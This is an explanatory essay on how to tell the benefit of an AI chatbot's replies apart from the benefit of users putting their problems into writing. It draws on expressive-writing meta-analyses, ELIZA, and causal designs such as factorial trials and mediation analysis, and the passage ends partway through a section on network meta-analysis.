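# Separating the AI's contribution from the user's own writing in evaluations of advice and support

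## Two possible sources of benefit: writing and being answered

Many people now take personal problems to AI chatbots, and researchers have begun to measure whether this helps them. The AI's contribution is hard to measure because users must put a problem into words to get an answer, and doing so can help even if no answer comes. An evaluation that attributes all of the improvement to the AI may therefore be counting some of the benefit of the user's own writing.

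Many people turn to AI for emotional support. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of American adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT. Kim (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아*, a Korean news report on the same survey, wrote that half of these users said talking to the AI makes them feel better when they are stressed or upset. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, described a study in which almost half of generative AI users with severe psychological distress turned to these tools for help.

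Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her partner over whose family to visit at New Year. That evening she types an account of it into a chatbot. The chatbot asks what she had hoped would happen and whether the subject has come up before, and she types two more paragraphs. It then suggests that her partner may have felt outnumbered and offers a way to reopen the conversation. After forty minutes she feels better.

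Any of several things could explain the change. Time passed, and anger tends to fade. She described the quarrel, which is an example of articulation, the user's act of putting a problem, feeling or question into words, whether or not anyone answers. The chatbot's questions drew out two paragraphs that she would not have written alone, which is called elicitation. The replies also contained an interpretation and a suggestion, which count as "model content", as does any information or reassurance they gave. She also felt heard, or at least believed that she was getting help. Psychologists use the word expectancy for improvement, or reported improvement, that comes from such a belief.

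Users' own accounts do not show how much of the benefit came from writing and how much from being answered. One Reddit contributor in *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025) described a complicated personal issue with all its background details, and credited ChatGPT with better advice than anyone had given in real life. The advice may have been that good, but writing out the details may also have helped. Another user in the same study found that ChatGPT "pretty much tells me what I know already", though in a generous way, and a user in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) likened the experience to "talking through things with a version of yourself".

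The two sources also affect each other. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students and their tutors, proposes that the wording of a question affects learning in two ways, because a fuller question gives the tutor more information and composing it makes the student think. Similarly, writing a careful account of the quarrel may help the woman directly and also get her a better reply.

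### Writing that nobody answers

Much of the later research on writing alone grew out of a small experiment on American undergraduates. Pennebaker and Beall (1986), in *Confronting a Traumatic Event*, had 46 students write for 15 minutes on four consecutive evenings, each alone in a cubicle. One group described trivial things, such as their living room or the shoes they had on. The other three groups wrote about upsetting experiences from their own lives. The first of these covered only their feelings, the second only the facts, and the third both. Pennebaker and Beall chose writing over talking so they could study disclosure without a listener's feedback. The students dropped their essays in a box and got no response.

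Writing about feelings worsened the students' mood immediately afterwards, but their health records suggested a later benefit. Students who wrote about both facts and feelings averaged 0.54 visits to the student health centre for illness before the experiment and 0.54 in the six months after it. Visits rose in every other group, including from 0.33 to 1.33 in the trivial-topic group, though some rise was to be expected because the later period was longer. With only 11 or 12 students in each group, the test of this difference gave p = .055, just above the conventional threshold of .05.

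Pennebaker and Beall called their results promising rather than definitive, and they recognised that students' expectations could have affected them. At the end of the last session, before the six months of records began, they had told every student that writing about trauma might benefit health. Some students had also started writing on their own. Because the comparison group wrote too, the experiment tested the effect of what people write about, and did not test whether writing is better than not writing. Researchers have since repeated the basic design many times, and *Experimental disclosure and its moderators* (2006), which pooled 146 randomised studies, found a small positive average effect.

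Psychologists have several explanations of how writing to nobody could help. One is that it puts events in order. Someone who remembers a quarrel as a jumble of remarks has to give it a sequence and some causes to write an account of it. Smyth and colleagues described earlier work in which people who did better after writing had used few causal and insight words at first and many by the last day, as though they were building a story. Smyth and colleagues noted that this evidence was correlational and designed an experiment to test whether the story was necessary for the benefit.

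Naming a feeling may also weaken it. In laboratory studies, attaching a word such as "sadness" to an unpleasant picture has reduced distress in people's own ratings and in bodily measures, although the effect has not appeared in some studies. The 1986 results fit loosely with this because, on most measures, students who wrote only the facts of a trauma resembled those who wrote about trivial topics.

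A third explanation concerns thinking more than emotion. People who try to explain something often notice a gap in their understanding, or find a solution, without any new information. Lombrozo (2024) reviewed the evidence for this in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*. For example, people overestimate how well they understand a zipper or a microwave oven until they try to explain how it works. Programmers have an informal version, "rubber-duck debugging", in which they find the fault in their code by explaining it to a toy duck. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) cites this practice as a reason to have users of AI tools spell out their thinking, but warns that the benefit has to justify the effort.

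Education research has partly separated the effect of explaining something from the effect of the explanation's content. Jarrett (2018), in *Self-explanation is a powerful learning technique*, summarised a meta-analysis by Kiran Bisra and colleagues of 64 studies with nearly 6,000 participants. Students prompted to explain material to themselves outperformed comparison students by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. Explaining it themselves worked better than getting an explanation from a teacher or textbook, which worked better than having none. So part of the benefit seems to come from the content, which someone else could supply, and part from producing it oneself. These findings about learning may not apply to personal problems such as quarrels, and Bisra's team wanted future studies to control better for time spent studying.

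The last mechanism is distance. Someone who writes about an event may come to see it more as an onlooker would. In the second of two experiments in *Stepping Back to Move Forward* (2016), participants wrote about a distressing experience, thought about it for the same length of time, or wrote about something unemotional. A day after the exercise ended, those who had written about the experience recalled it from a greater distance than either of the other groups, and this distance was associated with weaker emotional reactions one and six months later. The comparison with thinking suggests that writing has a benefit beyond that of mulling a problem over. Telling people to distance themselves as they write may not have the same benefit. Giovanetti and colleagues (2019) found more depressive symptoms after deliberately self-distanced writing than after ordinary expressive writing or no writing,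 chiefly among people already vulnerable to depression.

### ELIZA and the power of a question

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed ELIZA, the first chatbot, between 1964 and 1966 to study conversation between people and machines. It gave its users very little except questions. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program scans the user's sentence for keywords, splits the sentence according to a template, and reassembles the pieces into a reply. One template matches "I am" followed by any words, and turns "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The program can do this without processing the meaning of "unhappy".

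The program ranks keywords. It ranks "everybody" above "I" because people who complain about everybody usually have someone in mind. If a user types that everybody laughed at them, the program displays a question about who in particular they are thinking of. When a sentence contains no keyword, the program uses a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user typed earlier.

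The best-known script for Weizenbaum's ELIZA program imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who reflects clients' statements back to them instead of directing them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a psychiatrist can act as if he knows almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the doctor has a reason for asking. This assumption helps the patient continue to feel heard and understood, though that feeling may be an illusion. Weizenbaum called the knowledge and insight that people attributed to their conversational partner "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

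ELIZA established that a program can keep a person writing, and feeling understood, while contributing hardly any content of its own. It is not quite a pure case of elicitation, because the program offered slight reassurance when a user mentioned being depressed, replying that it was sorry to hear it. Weizenbaum also conceded that the script's questions rest on assumptions about the world. He did not measure whether anyone felt better afterwards.

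Current chatbots ask better questions, and there is some evidence that these questions can draw out fuller answers. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) found that answers to AI follow-up questions covered more themes than answers to a fixed questionnaire in three of four blocks of questions, even after adjusting for answer length. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) found that follow-up questions could make answers more specific and detailed, but not on every measure or in every subgroup. Both studies involved survey respondents, not people in distress. Still, someone talking to a chatbot probably writes different things from someone writing alone in a notebook, even before the chatbot gives any advice.

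### Telling the sources apart

The simplest evaluation measures people before and after they use a chatbot, but any change may partly reflect regression to the mean. An unusually high or low score tends to be followed by one closer to the person's average, because part of what made the first score extreme was temporary. The woman in the example opened the chatbot at her worst moment of the week. If she had gone to bed instead, a questionnaire the next morning would probably still have shown an improvement. It is also common for scores to rise in every group. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of AI help with gratitude writing, most measures of well-being rose regardless of the form of writing or AI assistance participants had.

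Comparing different kinds of users is not much better. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that people who articulated their reasoning to an AI later did better on similar tasks without it (a correlation of 0.36), while people who asked for solutions did worse (−0.22). This could be because articulating reasoning helps, or because more capable or motivated people do more of it.

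A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning treatments at random. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Any later difference between them comes from either the treatment or chance, and statistical tests estimate how easily chance could have produced it. The control group does not receive the treatment under study, and what its members do instead determines what the trial can show.

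In many trials, the control group only fills in the questionnaires. Researchers call this an assessment-only control, or a waitlist control if they promise the participants the treatment later. It controls for the passage of time and regression to the mean, since both affect the two groups equally. But only the chatbot group writes, answers the chatbot's questions, reads replies and expects help, so the difference between the groups reflects the combined effect of all four.

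An active control group does a plausible activity that takes about as much time and effort as using the chatbot. For example, in *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving*, Bennion, Hardy and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 112 older adults to a newer chatbot or a version of ELIZA. The most direct way to test the effect of putting something into words is a writing-only control group, which writes about the same subject and receives no reply. Any advantage the chatbot group has over this group comes from being questioned and answered, or from what people expect of a chatbot.

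Researchers usually express such differences as a standardised mean difference, or d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. A d of about 0.2 usually counts as small. Suppose a trial measures distress on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and the waitlist group ends at 5.0, the writing-only group at 4.2 and the chatbot group at 4.0. The chatbot has a moderate d of 0.5 against the waitlist but only 0.1 against writing. Without the writing group, the researchers would have published only the 0.5, and readers could not have known that writing alone would produce four fifths of that benefit.

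### What hangs on the difference

Numbers like these would change what a developer works on. Better advice could improve only the part of the benefit that comes from advice, so the company might do more good with better questions and shorter replies. A regulator has to weigh a chatbot's benefits against its risks, such as bad advice or leaks of private information. If writing on a blank page brings nearly the same relief without those risks, the regulator should credit the chatbot with only the small remainder. A user who learns that most of the benefit came from writing can use a notebook instead, which is cheap and private.

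But a notebook helps only people who write in it. Many people find it hard to start on a blank page, and *Supporting Without Taking Over* cites earlier research which found that AI assistance can make it easier to come up with ideas and put them into words. Even ELIZA appealed to people enough that they wanted to be alone with it, as IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes. So a chatbot that gives useless advice could still do good if it gets people to write who otherwise wouldn't. A trial that requires every participant to write cannot test this, because the benefit depends on whether people choose to write. Researchers would have to offer some people a chatbot and others a notebook, let them decide whether to use it, and count the people who never wrote anything as well as those who did.

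## Stating the question as a causal comparison

Statisticians make comparisons like these exact using potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the result a person would have under a particular treatment, whether or not they receive it. For the woman who quarrelled with her partner, let the outcome Y(w, r) be how far her distress falls by the next morning on a scale from 0 to 10. Here w is 1 if she writes an account of the quarrel and 0 if she doesn't, and r is 1 if she reads replies from the chatbot and 0 if she doesn't. She has four potential outcomes: Y(0,0) with neither, Y(1,0) with writing only, Y(0,1) with replies only, and Y(1,1) with both.

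A causal effect is the difference between two of these outcomes for the same person. Nobody can observe it, because the woman lives through the evening only once. But if researchers randomly assign many people to the four conditions, each group's average outcome estimates what the average would have been if everyone had been in that condition.

A chatbot usually has nothing to reply to until the user types something, so in the reply-only condition the woman could read a yoked reply, which the chatbot wrote for someone else with a similar problem. This would probably fit her quarrel less well than a reply to her own account, so the reply is not quite the same treatment with and without writing.

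### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. They are average falls in distress, so higher numbers are better.

| | No reply | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| **No writing** | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| **Writing** | 1.6 | 2.3 |

People who do nothing still improve by 1.0, because anger fades. The total effect of writing and replies together is 2.3 − 1.0 = 1.3. Writing alone adds 0.6 and a reply alone adds 0.4, which together are 0.3 less than the total effect. The remaining 0.3 is an interaction, which occurs when the effect of one intervention depends on whether participants also receive the other (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025, *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*). Here the reply adds 0.4 for people who have not written and 0.7 for people who have.

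The interaction could be positive because a fuller account gets a better reply, or because someone who has put events in order can make more use of an interpretation. It could be negative if writing had already led the woman to see that her partner felt outnumbered, because she would then learn nothing new from the chatbot's suggestion. If the last figure in the table were 1.7 instead of 2.3, the interaction would be −0.3, and a reply would add only 0.1 after writing.

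The size of an interaction also depends on how researchers measure effects. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for medical researchers, explains that an effect can be expressed as a difference or as a ratio. On the ratio scale, writing in the example multiplies the improvement by 1.6 and a reply multiplies it by 1.4. Together these predict an improvement of 2.24, so the interaction almost disappears. According to the guideline, neither scale points to a particular biological mechanism. For the same reason, an interaction of 0.3 would not prove that writing and replies work through a shared psychological process. Differences are still the better guide to decisions, because a user cares how many points of distress the chatbot removes.

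### Why the model has no single share

The model's share of the 1.3 depends on how we count the interaction. If we credit the reply with what it does alone, its share is 0.4 out of 1.3, or 31%. If we credit it with what it adds after writing, its share is 0.7 out of 1.3, or 54%. Splitting the interaction evenly gives 42%. By the same reasoning, the share due to writing is either 46% or 69%. The two larger shares add up to 123% because each includes the whole interaction.

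More data would not settle this, because the extra 0.3 appears only when people both write and get a reply. Assigning it to either one is a matter of convention. If the two did not interact, the reply would add 0.4 whether or not people wrote, and the question would have one answer.

*Estimands for factorial trials* (Kahan, Morris and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that in trials of two medical treatments, the effect of one is not well defined until researchers specify who receives the other. An evaluator of chatbots therefore has to start from a decision somebody faces and choose the comparison that fits it.

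| Practical question | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Is writing to a chatbot better than doing nothing? | Both, against neither | 1.3 |
| Would someone who already writes about the problem gain from replies? | Both, against writing only | 0.7 |
| Would ready-made advice help someone who will not write? | Reply only, against neither | 0.4 |
| Would a notebook help someone who has no chatbot? | Writing only, against neither | 0.6 |
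| Should a service that offers ready-made advice have people write first? | Both, against reply only | 0.9 |

A trial that assigns people to all four conditions is a 2×2 factorial trial. The usual analysis compares everyone who got a reply with everyone who did not. With equal groups, this gives 1.85 − 1.30 = 0.55, which is halfway between the reply's effects with and without writing. This figure is right only for a population in which half the people write. The 2022 paper by Kahan and colleagues explains that this pooled analysis assumes the two treatments do not interact, while comparing the four groups separately does not require that assumption.

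Suppose 30% of people would write an account of their problem without a chatbot. If replies had no influence on who writes, offering them to everyone would add 0.4 for the 70% who wouldn't write and 0.7 for the 30% who would, an average of 0.49. But replies do influence who writes, because chatbots ask questions that prompt people to write.

### When the chatbot's questions cause the writing

Suppose a chatbot opens with general advice about family quarrels and then asks what happened, which raises the share of people who write an account from 30% to 80%. For simplicity, we assume that the four figures in the first table hold for every person. The average improvement is then 0.8 × 2.3 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 2.12 with the chatbot and 0.3 × 1.6 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 1.18 without it. The chatbot's total effect is 0.94, almost twice the 0.49 it would have if it did not change whether people write an account.

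Writing is now a mediator, which means that the treatment changes it and it in turn changes the outcome. The 0.49 is the natural direct effect, which is the effect the replies would have if each person wrote only what they would have written without the replies. The other 0.45 is the natural indirect effect, which is the effect the replies have by changing what each person writes.

*Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* sets out a finer division into four parts, which can be worked out from the same figures:

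- 0.40 is what replies would do if nobody wrote.
- 0.09 is the interaction among the 30% who would have written anyway (0.3 × 0.3).
- 0.30 is the effect of writing alone among the extra 50% who write because of the chatbot (0.5 × 0.6).
- 0.15 is the interaction among those same people (0.5 × 0.3).

*Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* explains how to turn these parts into percentages. In the example, mediation accounts for 48% of the total effect and interaction for 26%. The percentages overlap because the final 0.15 counts towards both.

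The 0.45 can be credited to both the user, who did the elicited writing, and the chatbot, which caused it. A health service deciding whether to offer the chatbot should count the full 0.45, while a developer working on the advice needs the effect with the writing held fixed. But a printed list of questions might get many of the same people to write, in which case much of the 0.45 would not require an AI.

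Holding writing fixed can mean two things. The natural direct effect keeps each person's writing at the level it would have had without replies. A controlled direct effect sets writing at the same level for everyone, so in the example the effect is 0.4 if nobody writes and 0.7 if everyone does. In practice, people write different amounts, so a researcher might ask what replies add when everyone writes 300 words.

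Writing 300 words in answer to a chatbot's questions may be very different from writing 300 words alone. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) discusses studies in which one experiment measures how a treatment changes the mediator and another measures how the mediator changes the outcome. Their results are difficult to combine if the mediator effectively differs between the two experiments. Researchers often use dose matching, which makes groups equal in time spent, words written and number of sessions. The groups can still write about different things, so a dose-matched trial's estimate of what the replies add may include some of the effect of elicitation.

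### What the assumptions demand

Estimating the total effect of replies is fairly easy because researchers can randomly assign who gets them. Estimating the effect with writing held fixed is much harder because writing is a mediator, and *Testing Mechanisms* (2024) points out that a mediator is often not randomly assigned even when the treatment is. People in the chatbot group still decide how much to type. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* warns that including such a mediator "breaks" the experimental design by introducing non-randomised data.

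*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a statistics textbook, gives the assumptions needed to estimate a controlled direct effect. People who get replies must be comparable with people who don't, which random assignment ensures. Within each group, people who write a lot must also be comparable with people who write little, after adjusting for their recorded characteristics. This second assumption is hard to believe when people are writing about personal problems, because whatever leads them to write more, such as motivation or distress, may also affect how they feel the next day.

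The natural direct effect requires the further assumption that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, how much they would write without replies is unrelated to how they would feel with replies. No experiment can check this, because the same person would have to get replies and also write as if they had not. The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and the textbook remarks that a strict follower of his would regard this kind of analysis as metaphysics.

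Conversations also tend to violate the assumptions. Suppose the chatbot's first reply makes the woman feel understood, and this feeling both leads her to write more and directly reduces her distress. The chatbot has then produced a common cause of her writing and her improvement. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) cites a proof that, without additional assumptions, researchers cannot identify natural direct and indirect effects in such a case, even if they measure the feeling perfectly.

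Researchers can still estimate controlled direct effects here. They can record how people feel after each reply, estimate how likely each person was to keep writing given everything up to that point, and give more weight to people whose choice to continue or stop was unlikely. This corrects for feeling understood without treating it as a fixed background characteristic. It works only if they have recorded every important common cause at every turn of the conversation.

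The alternative is to change the writing by experiment. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) recommends factorial designs when researchers can set the mediator, here the writing, directly. When they can't, it suggests encouragement designs, in which they nudge a randomly chosen group, for example by urging half of the participants to write another page. This would give information mainly about people who respond to the nudge, and it assumes that the nudge affects distress only by changing what participants write.

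Researchers could also split the replies into parts. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes the double-blind placebo trial as this type of design. Patients in both groups know they may be getting the drug, so their expectations should be the same. The difference between the groups then isolates the chemical's effect, so researchers don't have to measure expectations. Similarly, a trial could compare a chatbot that only asks questions with one that asks the same questions and also gives advice.

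The placebo design fails if side effects reveal to patients that they are on the real drug, and the chatbot version can fail in a similar way. Advice often makes people write more, for example to explain that they have already tried it. A chatbot's questions can also suggest interpretations, such as when it asks whether the user's partner might have felt outnumbered.

### Why later messages mislead

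An analyst can go wrong by using a chatbot study's transcripts to hold writing fixed after the event, for instance by comparing only the people in each group who wrote a lot. Another invented example shows how this can happen.

Suppose 100 people write alone and another 100 use a chatbot, and neither the chatbot's replies nor any extra writing affects anyone's distress. Each group contains 50 keen people, whose distress falls by 2.5 regardless, and 50 reluctant ones, whose distress falls by 1.5. Among those writing alone, only the keen people write a second page. In the chatbot group, everyone writes a second page because the chatbot asks them questions.

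Comparing the full groups gives the correct answer, since both improve by an average of 2.0. Among only the people who wrote a second page, those who wrote alone are all keen and improved by 2.5, while those who used the chatbot are a mixture and improved by 2.0. The chatbot appears to have done harm, although it had no effect on improvement. As the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* explains, an analysis like this compares different sets of people, because the treatment changed who reached the second page.

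Comparing people within the chatbot group is no more reliable. If only the keen people had written a lot, the analyst would have found that heavy writers improved by one point more than light writers, and might have wrongly credited the writing. The comparison can also make writing look less helpful than it is, because the most distressed people may have the most to write about.

Controlling for word count has the same flaw, because it compares the groups among users who wrote similar amounts and then averages the results. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) lists this among three common mistakes. The others are dropping participants because of something that happened after treatment began, and analysing only a subset chosen on that basis. In a chatbot trial, the equivalents would be excluding anyone who sent fewer than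 three messages, or reporting results only for "engaged" users. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls adjusting for posttreatment variables "almost always a bad idea".

The same problem arises in research on how officials answer emails. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which American election officials received questions about voting from people with Latino or non-Latino white names. The officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. This comparison is sound. But the researchers also compared how friendly the answers were, and they could do this only for officials who answered. If the name affected who answered, the officials who answered emails with Latino names may have differed to begin with from those who answered the others.

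*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) measured the emotional tone of the messages between participants and a chatbot. Each side's tone predicted how happy participants were afterwards, even with the other side's tone held constant. This does not show how the chatbot's tone would affect happiness if the user's writing stayed the same, because the chatbot's earlier messages had influenced what participants wrote, and the chatbot also mirrored their tone. Someone whose mood was already improving would probably have written more cheerfully, received more cheerful replies and ended up happier.

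### The first message as a baseline

A user writes the first message before seeing any reply, so its length, its tone and the seriousness of the problem it describes can serve as baseline measurements, like age or an initial questionnaire score. Adjusting for them makes the estimate more precise without introducing this bias. Researchers can also ask whether replies help people who began with a long account more than people who began with a single line. Heffner and colleagues used first messages to check whether their two groups had started out alike.

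This is safe only if the treatment has not affected the message. Someone who knows a chatbot will answer may write differently from someone who knows nobody will, perhaps by explaining more background or asking for advice. Researchers can avoid this problem by having everyone write the first message before assigning them to groups, or at least before telling them their group.

Asking people questions before a treatment can change how they react to it, a problem that Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. In a chatbot trial, writing the first message is also part of the treatment, since it may help by itself. If everyone has to write one, the trial has no group that neither writes nor gets a reply. It can then estimate the 0.7 that replies add for people who have already written, but not the 1.3 difference between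 using a chatbot and doing nothing.

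## How much writing alone helps: the meta-analyses

In the invented example, people who wrote about a quarrel and got no reply improved by 0.6 points more than people who did nothing. Psychologists have been trying to measure the real effect for 40 years. Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling (2018), in *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms*, note that English-language journals had published over 200 studies of expressive writing by 2009. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into a weighted average, now mostly put the benefit at about 0.15 standard deviations or less. But the control groups in most of the trials behind that figure also write, so those trials don't compare writing with doing nothing.

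### The standard procedure

Researchers call the method expressive writing, and most still follow a procedure close to Pennebaker and Beall's. *Emotional and physical health benefits of expressive writing* (Baikie and Wilhelm, 2005) reproduces typical instructions. Participants write their "very deepest thoughts and feelings" about the most traumatic experience of their lives or an important emotional issue that has affected them. They may connect the topic to their parents, friends or partners, or to the person they used to be or would like to become. They can write about the same topic every day or choose a new one. The researchers promise confidentiality and tell participants not to worry about spelling or grammar. The only rule is to keep writing until the time is up.

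A session lasts 15 to 20 minutes, and participants complete three to five sessions, often on consecutive days. The control group writes about a neutral topic, such as a room or the day's plans, as factually as possible and without emotions or opinions. Neither group gets feedback. In the 39 trials that Reinhold and colleagues analysed, participants wrote for an average of 17.5 minutes in each of 3.8 sessions, or a little over an hour in total.

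### From 0.47 to 0.15

The first meta-analysis suggested that writing worked about as well as many psychological treatments. *Written Emotional Expression* (Smyth, 1998) combined 13 randomised experiments with 806 physically and mentally healthy participants. A month or more after writing, participants who had written about traumatic events were better off than those who had written about neutral topics, by an average d of 0.47. The effect was 0.68 for physiological measures such as immune function and 0.66 for psychological well-being. It was smaller for general functioning, such as school grades or finding a new job (0.33), and close to zero for habits such as exercise and drinking (0.03).

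Smyth illustrated the average effect as equivalent to an illness rate of 61% in the control group and 38% among the writers.

Some possible problems with this estimate made little difference. One experiment with only 40 participants had a d above 2, but the average without it was still 0.41. Pennebaker was an author of eight of the 13 studies, but the other five had slightly larger effects on average. A more serious problem was that the results varied by more than chance would explain, while Smyth used a fixed-effects analysis, which in effect treats every study as an estimate of one common effect. A random-effects analysis estimates the average of true effects that may differ from study to study. It usually has a wider margin of error but is a better basis for predicting what happens in new settings.

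The estimates fell as reviewers looked at more studies and different groups of people. Baikie and Wilhelm describe a meta-analysis by Frisina and colleagues (2004) that found an overall d of 0.19 across nine studies of people with physical or psychiatric illnesses. The effect was 0.21 for physical health in medical patients and 0.07 for psychological health in psychiatric patients, the latter too small to distinguish from zero.

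Meads and Nouwen (2005), in *Does emotional disclosure have any effects?*, gathered 61 trials and found no clear improvement in objectively measured physical health or in most other outcomes. Most trials had fewer than 100 participants, and the median quality score across all the trials was 0 on the Jadad scale, which runs from 0 to 5.

The largest review, Frattaroli's *Experimental disclosure and its moderators*, found an average effect of r = .075 in a random-effects analysis. Here r is the correlation between being in the expressive-writing group and having a better outcome. To compare this with Smyth's result, we need to convert it to d.

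Suppose the two groups are the same size, the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the group averages differ by d. If we code group membership as 0 or 1, it has a standard deviation of 1/2, and its covariance with the outcome is d/4. The outcome's variance across everyone is 1 + d²/4, because the gap between the groups adds to the spread within them. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives r = d/√(d² + 4), which rearranges to d = 2r/√(1 − r²). With r = .075:

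- 2r = 0.150
- 1 − r² = 1 − 0.005625 = 0.994375, and its square root is 0.9972
- d = 0.150/0.9972 = 0.1504

The effect is therefore about 0.15, a third of Smyth's estimate. On a distress scale with a standard deviation of 2, that is 0.3 points. In Smyth's illustration, it would reduce illness from about 54% to 46%.

### The later reviews

Most reviews since then have covered a narrower range of people or outcomes. *How Effective Are Expressive Writing Interventions for Adolescents?* (Travagin, Margola and Revenson, 2015) covered people aged 10 to 18. Reinhold and colleagues reviewed effects on depressive symptoms in physically healthy adults, excluding trials that recruited people because of a trauma. Guo's 2023 review, as summarised in Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress*, covered anxiety, depression and stress symptoms in people who were healthy or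 had only mild problems. *Find a Resting Place for Your Emotions and Make it Yours* (2023) covered Asian populations, and *Do expressive writing interventions have positive effects on Koreans?* (Lee, Kim and Lim, 2023) covered studies published in Korea.

The table gives each average effect size as d or as Hedges' g, which is d corrected for small samples.

| Review | Studies | People and outcomes | Average effect |
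|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth | 13 | Healthy people, various outcomes | 0.47 |
| Frisina and colleagues, as described by Baikie and Wilhelm | 9 | Medical and psychiatric patients, health | 0.19 |
| *Experimental disclosure and its moderators* | 146 | Healthy and ill people, various outcomes | 0.15 |
| Travagin and colleagues | 21 | Adolescents, various outcomes | 0.13 |
| Reinhold and colleagues | 39 | Physically healthy adults, depressive symptoms | 0.03, not significant |
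| Guo, as described by Simply Psychology | 31 | Healthy people and people with mild problems; depression, anxiety and stress | 0.12 |
| *Find a Resting Place for Your Emotions and Make it Yours* | 11 | Asian populations, quality of life | 0.05, not significant |
| Lee and colleagues | 29 | Koreans, various outcomes | 0.33, or 0.16 after correction for publication bias |

The table omits one large review because it did not compare the writers with anyone. *A Meta-Analysis of Expressive Writing on Posttraumatic Stress, Posttraumatic Growth* (Pavlacic, Buchanan and colleagues, 2019) looked only at the groups that did expressive writing and found a small effect on post-traumatic stress, and a medium to large one in studies that required a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Some of this improvement is probably regression to the mean, which should be strongest among people whose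 symptoms are severe enough for a diagnosis.

More specialised reviews also report uneven benefits. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals* found the most consistent improvements in depressive and post-traumatic symptoms, and less change in anxiety. In one study it covers, the average depression score fell from 3.93 to 3.03, while the anxiety score barely changed, from 7.39 to 7.32. *Therapeutic Writing Interventions for Adults With Chronic Pain* reports mixed and often temporary psychological effects.

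Some researchers ask people to write about pleasant things instead, such as their best possible future or something they are grateful for. *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations* (2025) found fairly consistent benefits for well-being, but rated every study as poor or fair in quality.

### Why the reviews disagree

The reviews that found no effect and those that found a small one disagree less than they appear to. The 95% confidence interval runs from a harm of 0.09 to a benefit of 0.16 in Reinhold's review, and from a benefit of 0.04 to 0.21 in Guo's. A true benefit of 0.10 would fall within both intervals.

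However, Reinhold's average includes one study with a very large benefit of 2.1. Without it, the interval runs only from a benefit of 0.03 to a harm of 0.06 and does not overlap with Guo's. The two reviews included different trials, and Guo counted anxiety and stress as well as depression. Expressive writing may therefore have some effect on distress in general but practically none on depressive symptoms in physically healthy adults.

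Their results also differ on timing. Reinhold and colleagues found a benefit of 0.09 immediately after the last session and none at the first follow-up, which came 6.4 months later on average. Guo found an effect at follow-up but not immediately. Reinhold and colleagues had 22 comparisons for the immediate result and 61 for the follow-up, so they suspect that the immediate result reflects which studies happened to report outcomes at that point.

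Reinhold and colleagues found little support for another possible explanation of a null result, that healthy people have few symptoms to lose. In about 40% of cases the average starting score was above the cut-off for mild depression, and samples that started out more depressed did not benefit more.

The average effect can also be small because writing helps some people and harms others. Baikie and Wilhelm cite studies in which adult survivors of childhood abuse and a group of eight Vietnam veterans with PTSD were worse off than controls after expressive writing.

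Publication bias explains some of the differences. Studies with positive results are more likely to be published, so an average of published studies tends to be too high. Lee and colleagues found signs of this in the Korean research. When they used the trim-and-fill method to estimate the missing results and add them to the average, the effect fell from 0.33 to 0.16. But publication bias probably does not explain the whole decline since 1998. The unpublished studies in Smyth's review had almost the same average effect as the published ones, and Reinhold and colleagues found no evidence of missing studies in their review.

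The choice of participants may matter more. In Smyth's review, the effect on psychological well-being was 0.76 for students and 0.34 for everyone else, so a review with fewer students would probably find a smaller effect. But nobody has a full explanation. Rude, Lantrip and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects*, acknowledge that the results have been hard to replicate and the conditions for getting an effect are unclear.

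### Writing about a room compared with not writing

All 13 studies in Smyth's review and most of those in Reinhold's compared emotional writing with neutral writing, as Pennebaker and Beall's experiment did. If describing a room for an hour also helps people a little, perhaps because they expect the study to help them, the comparison subtracts that benefit. The 0.15 therefore does not measure the effect of writing compared with doing nothing.

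Gerger, Werner and colleagues (2021) come closer to that comparison in *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of expressive writing treatments compared with psychotherapy*. Their network meta-analysis covered 44 trials with 7,724 adult trauma survivors. A network meta-analysis links trials of different pairs of treatments, so trials comparing A with B and B with C also provide indirect evidence about how A compares with C.

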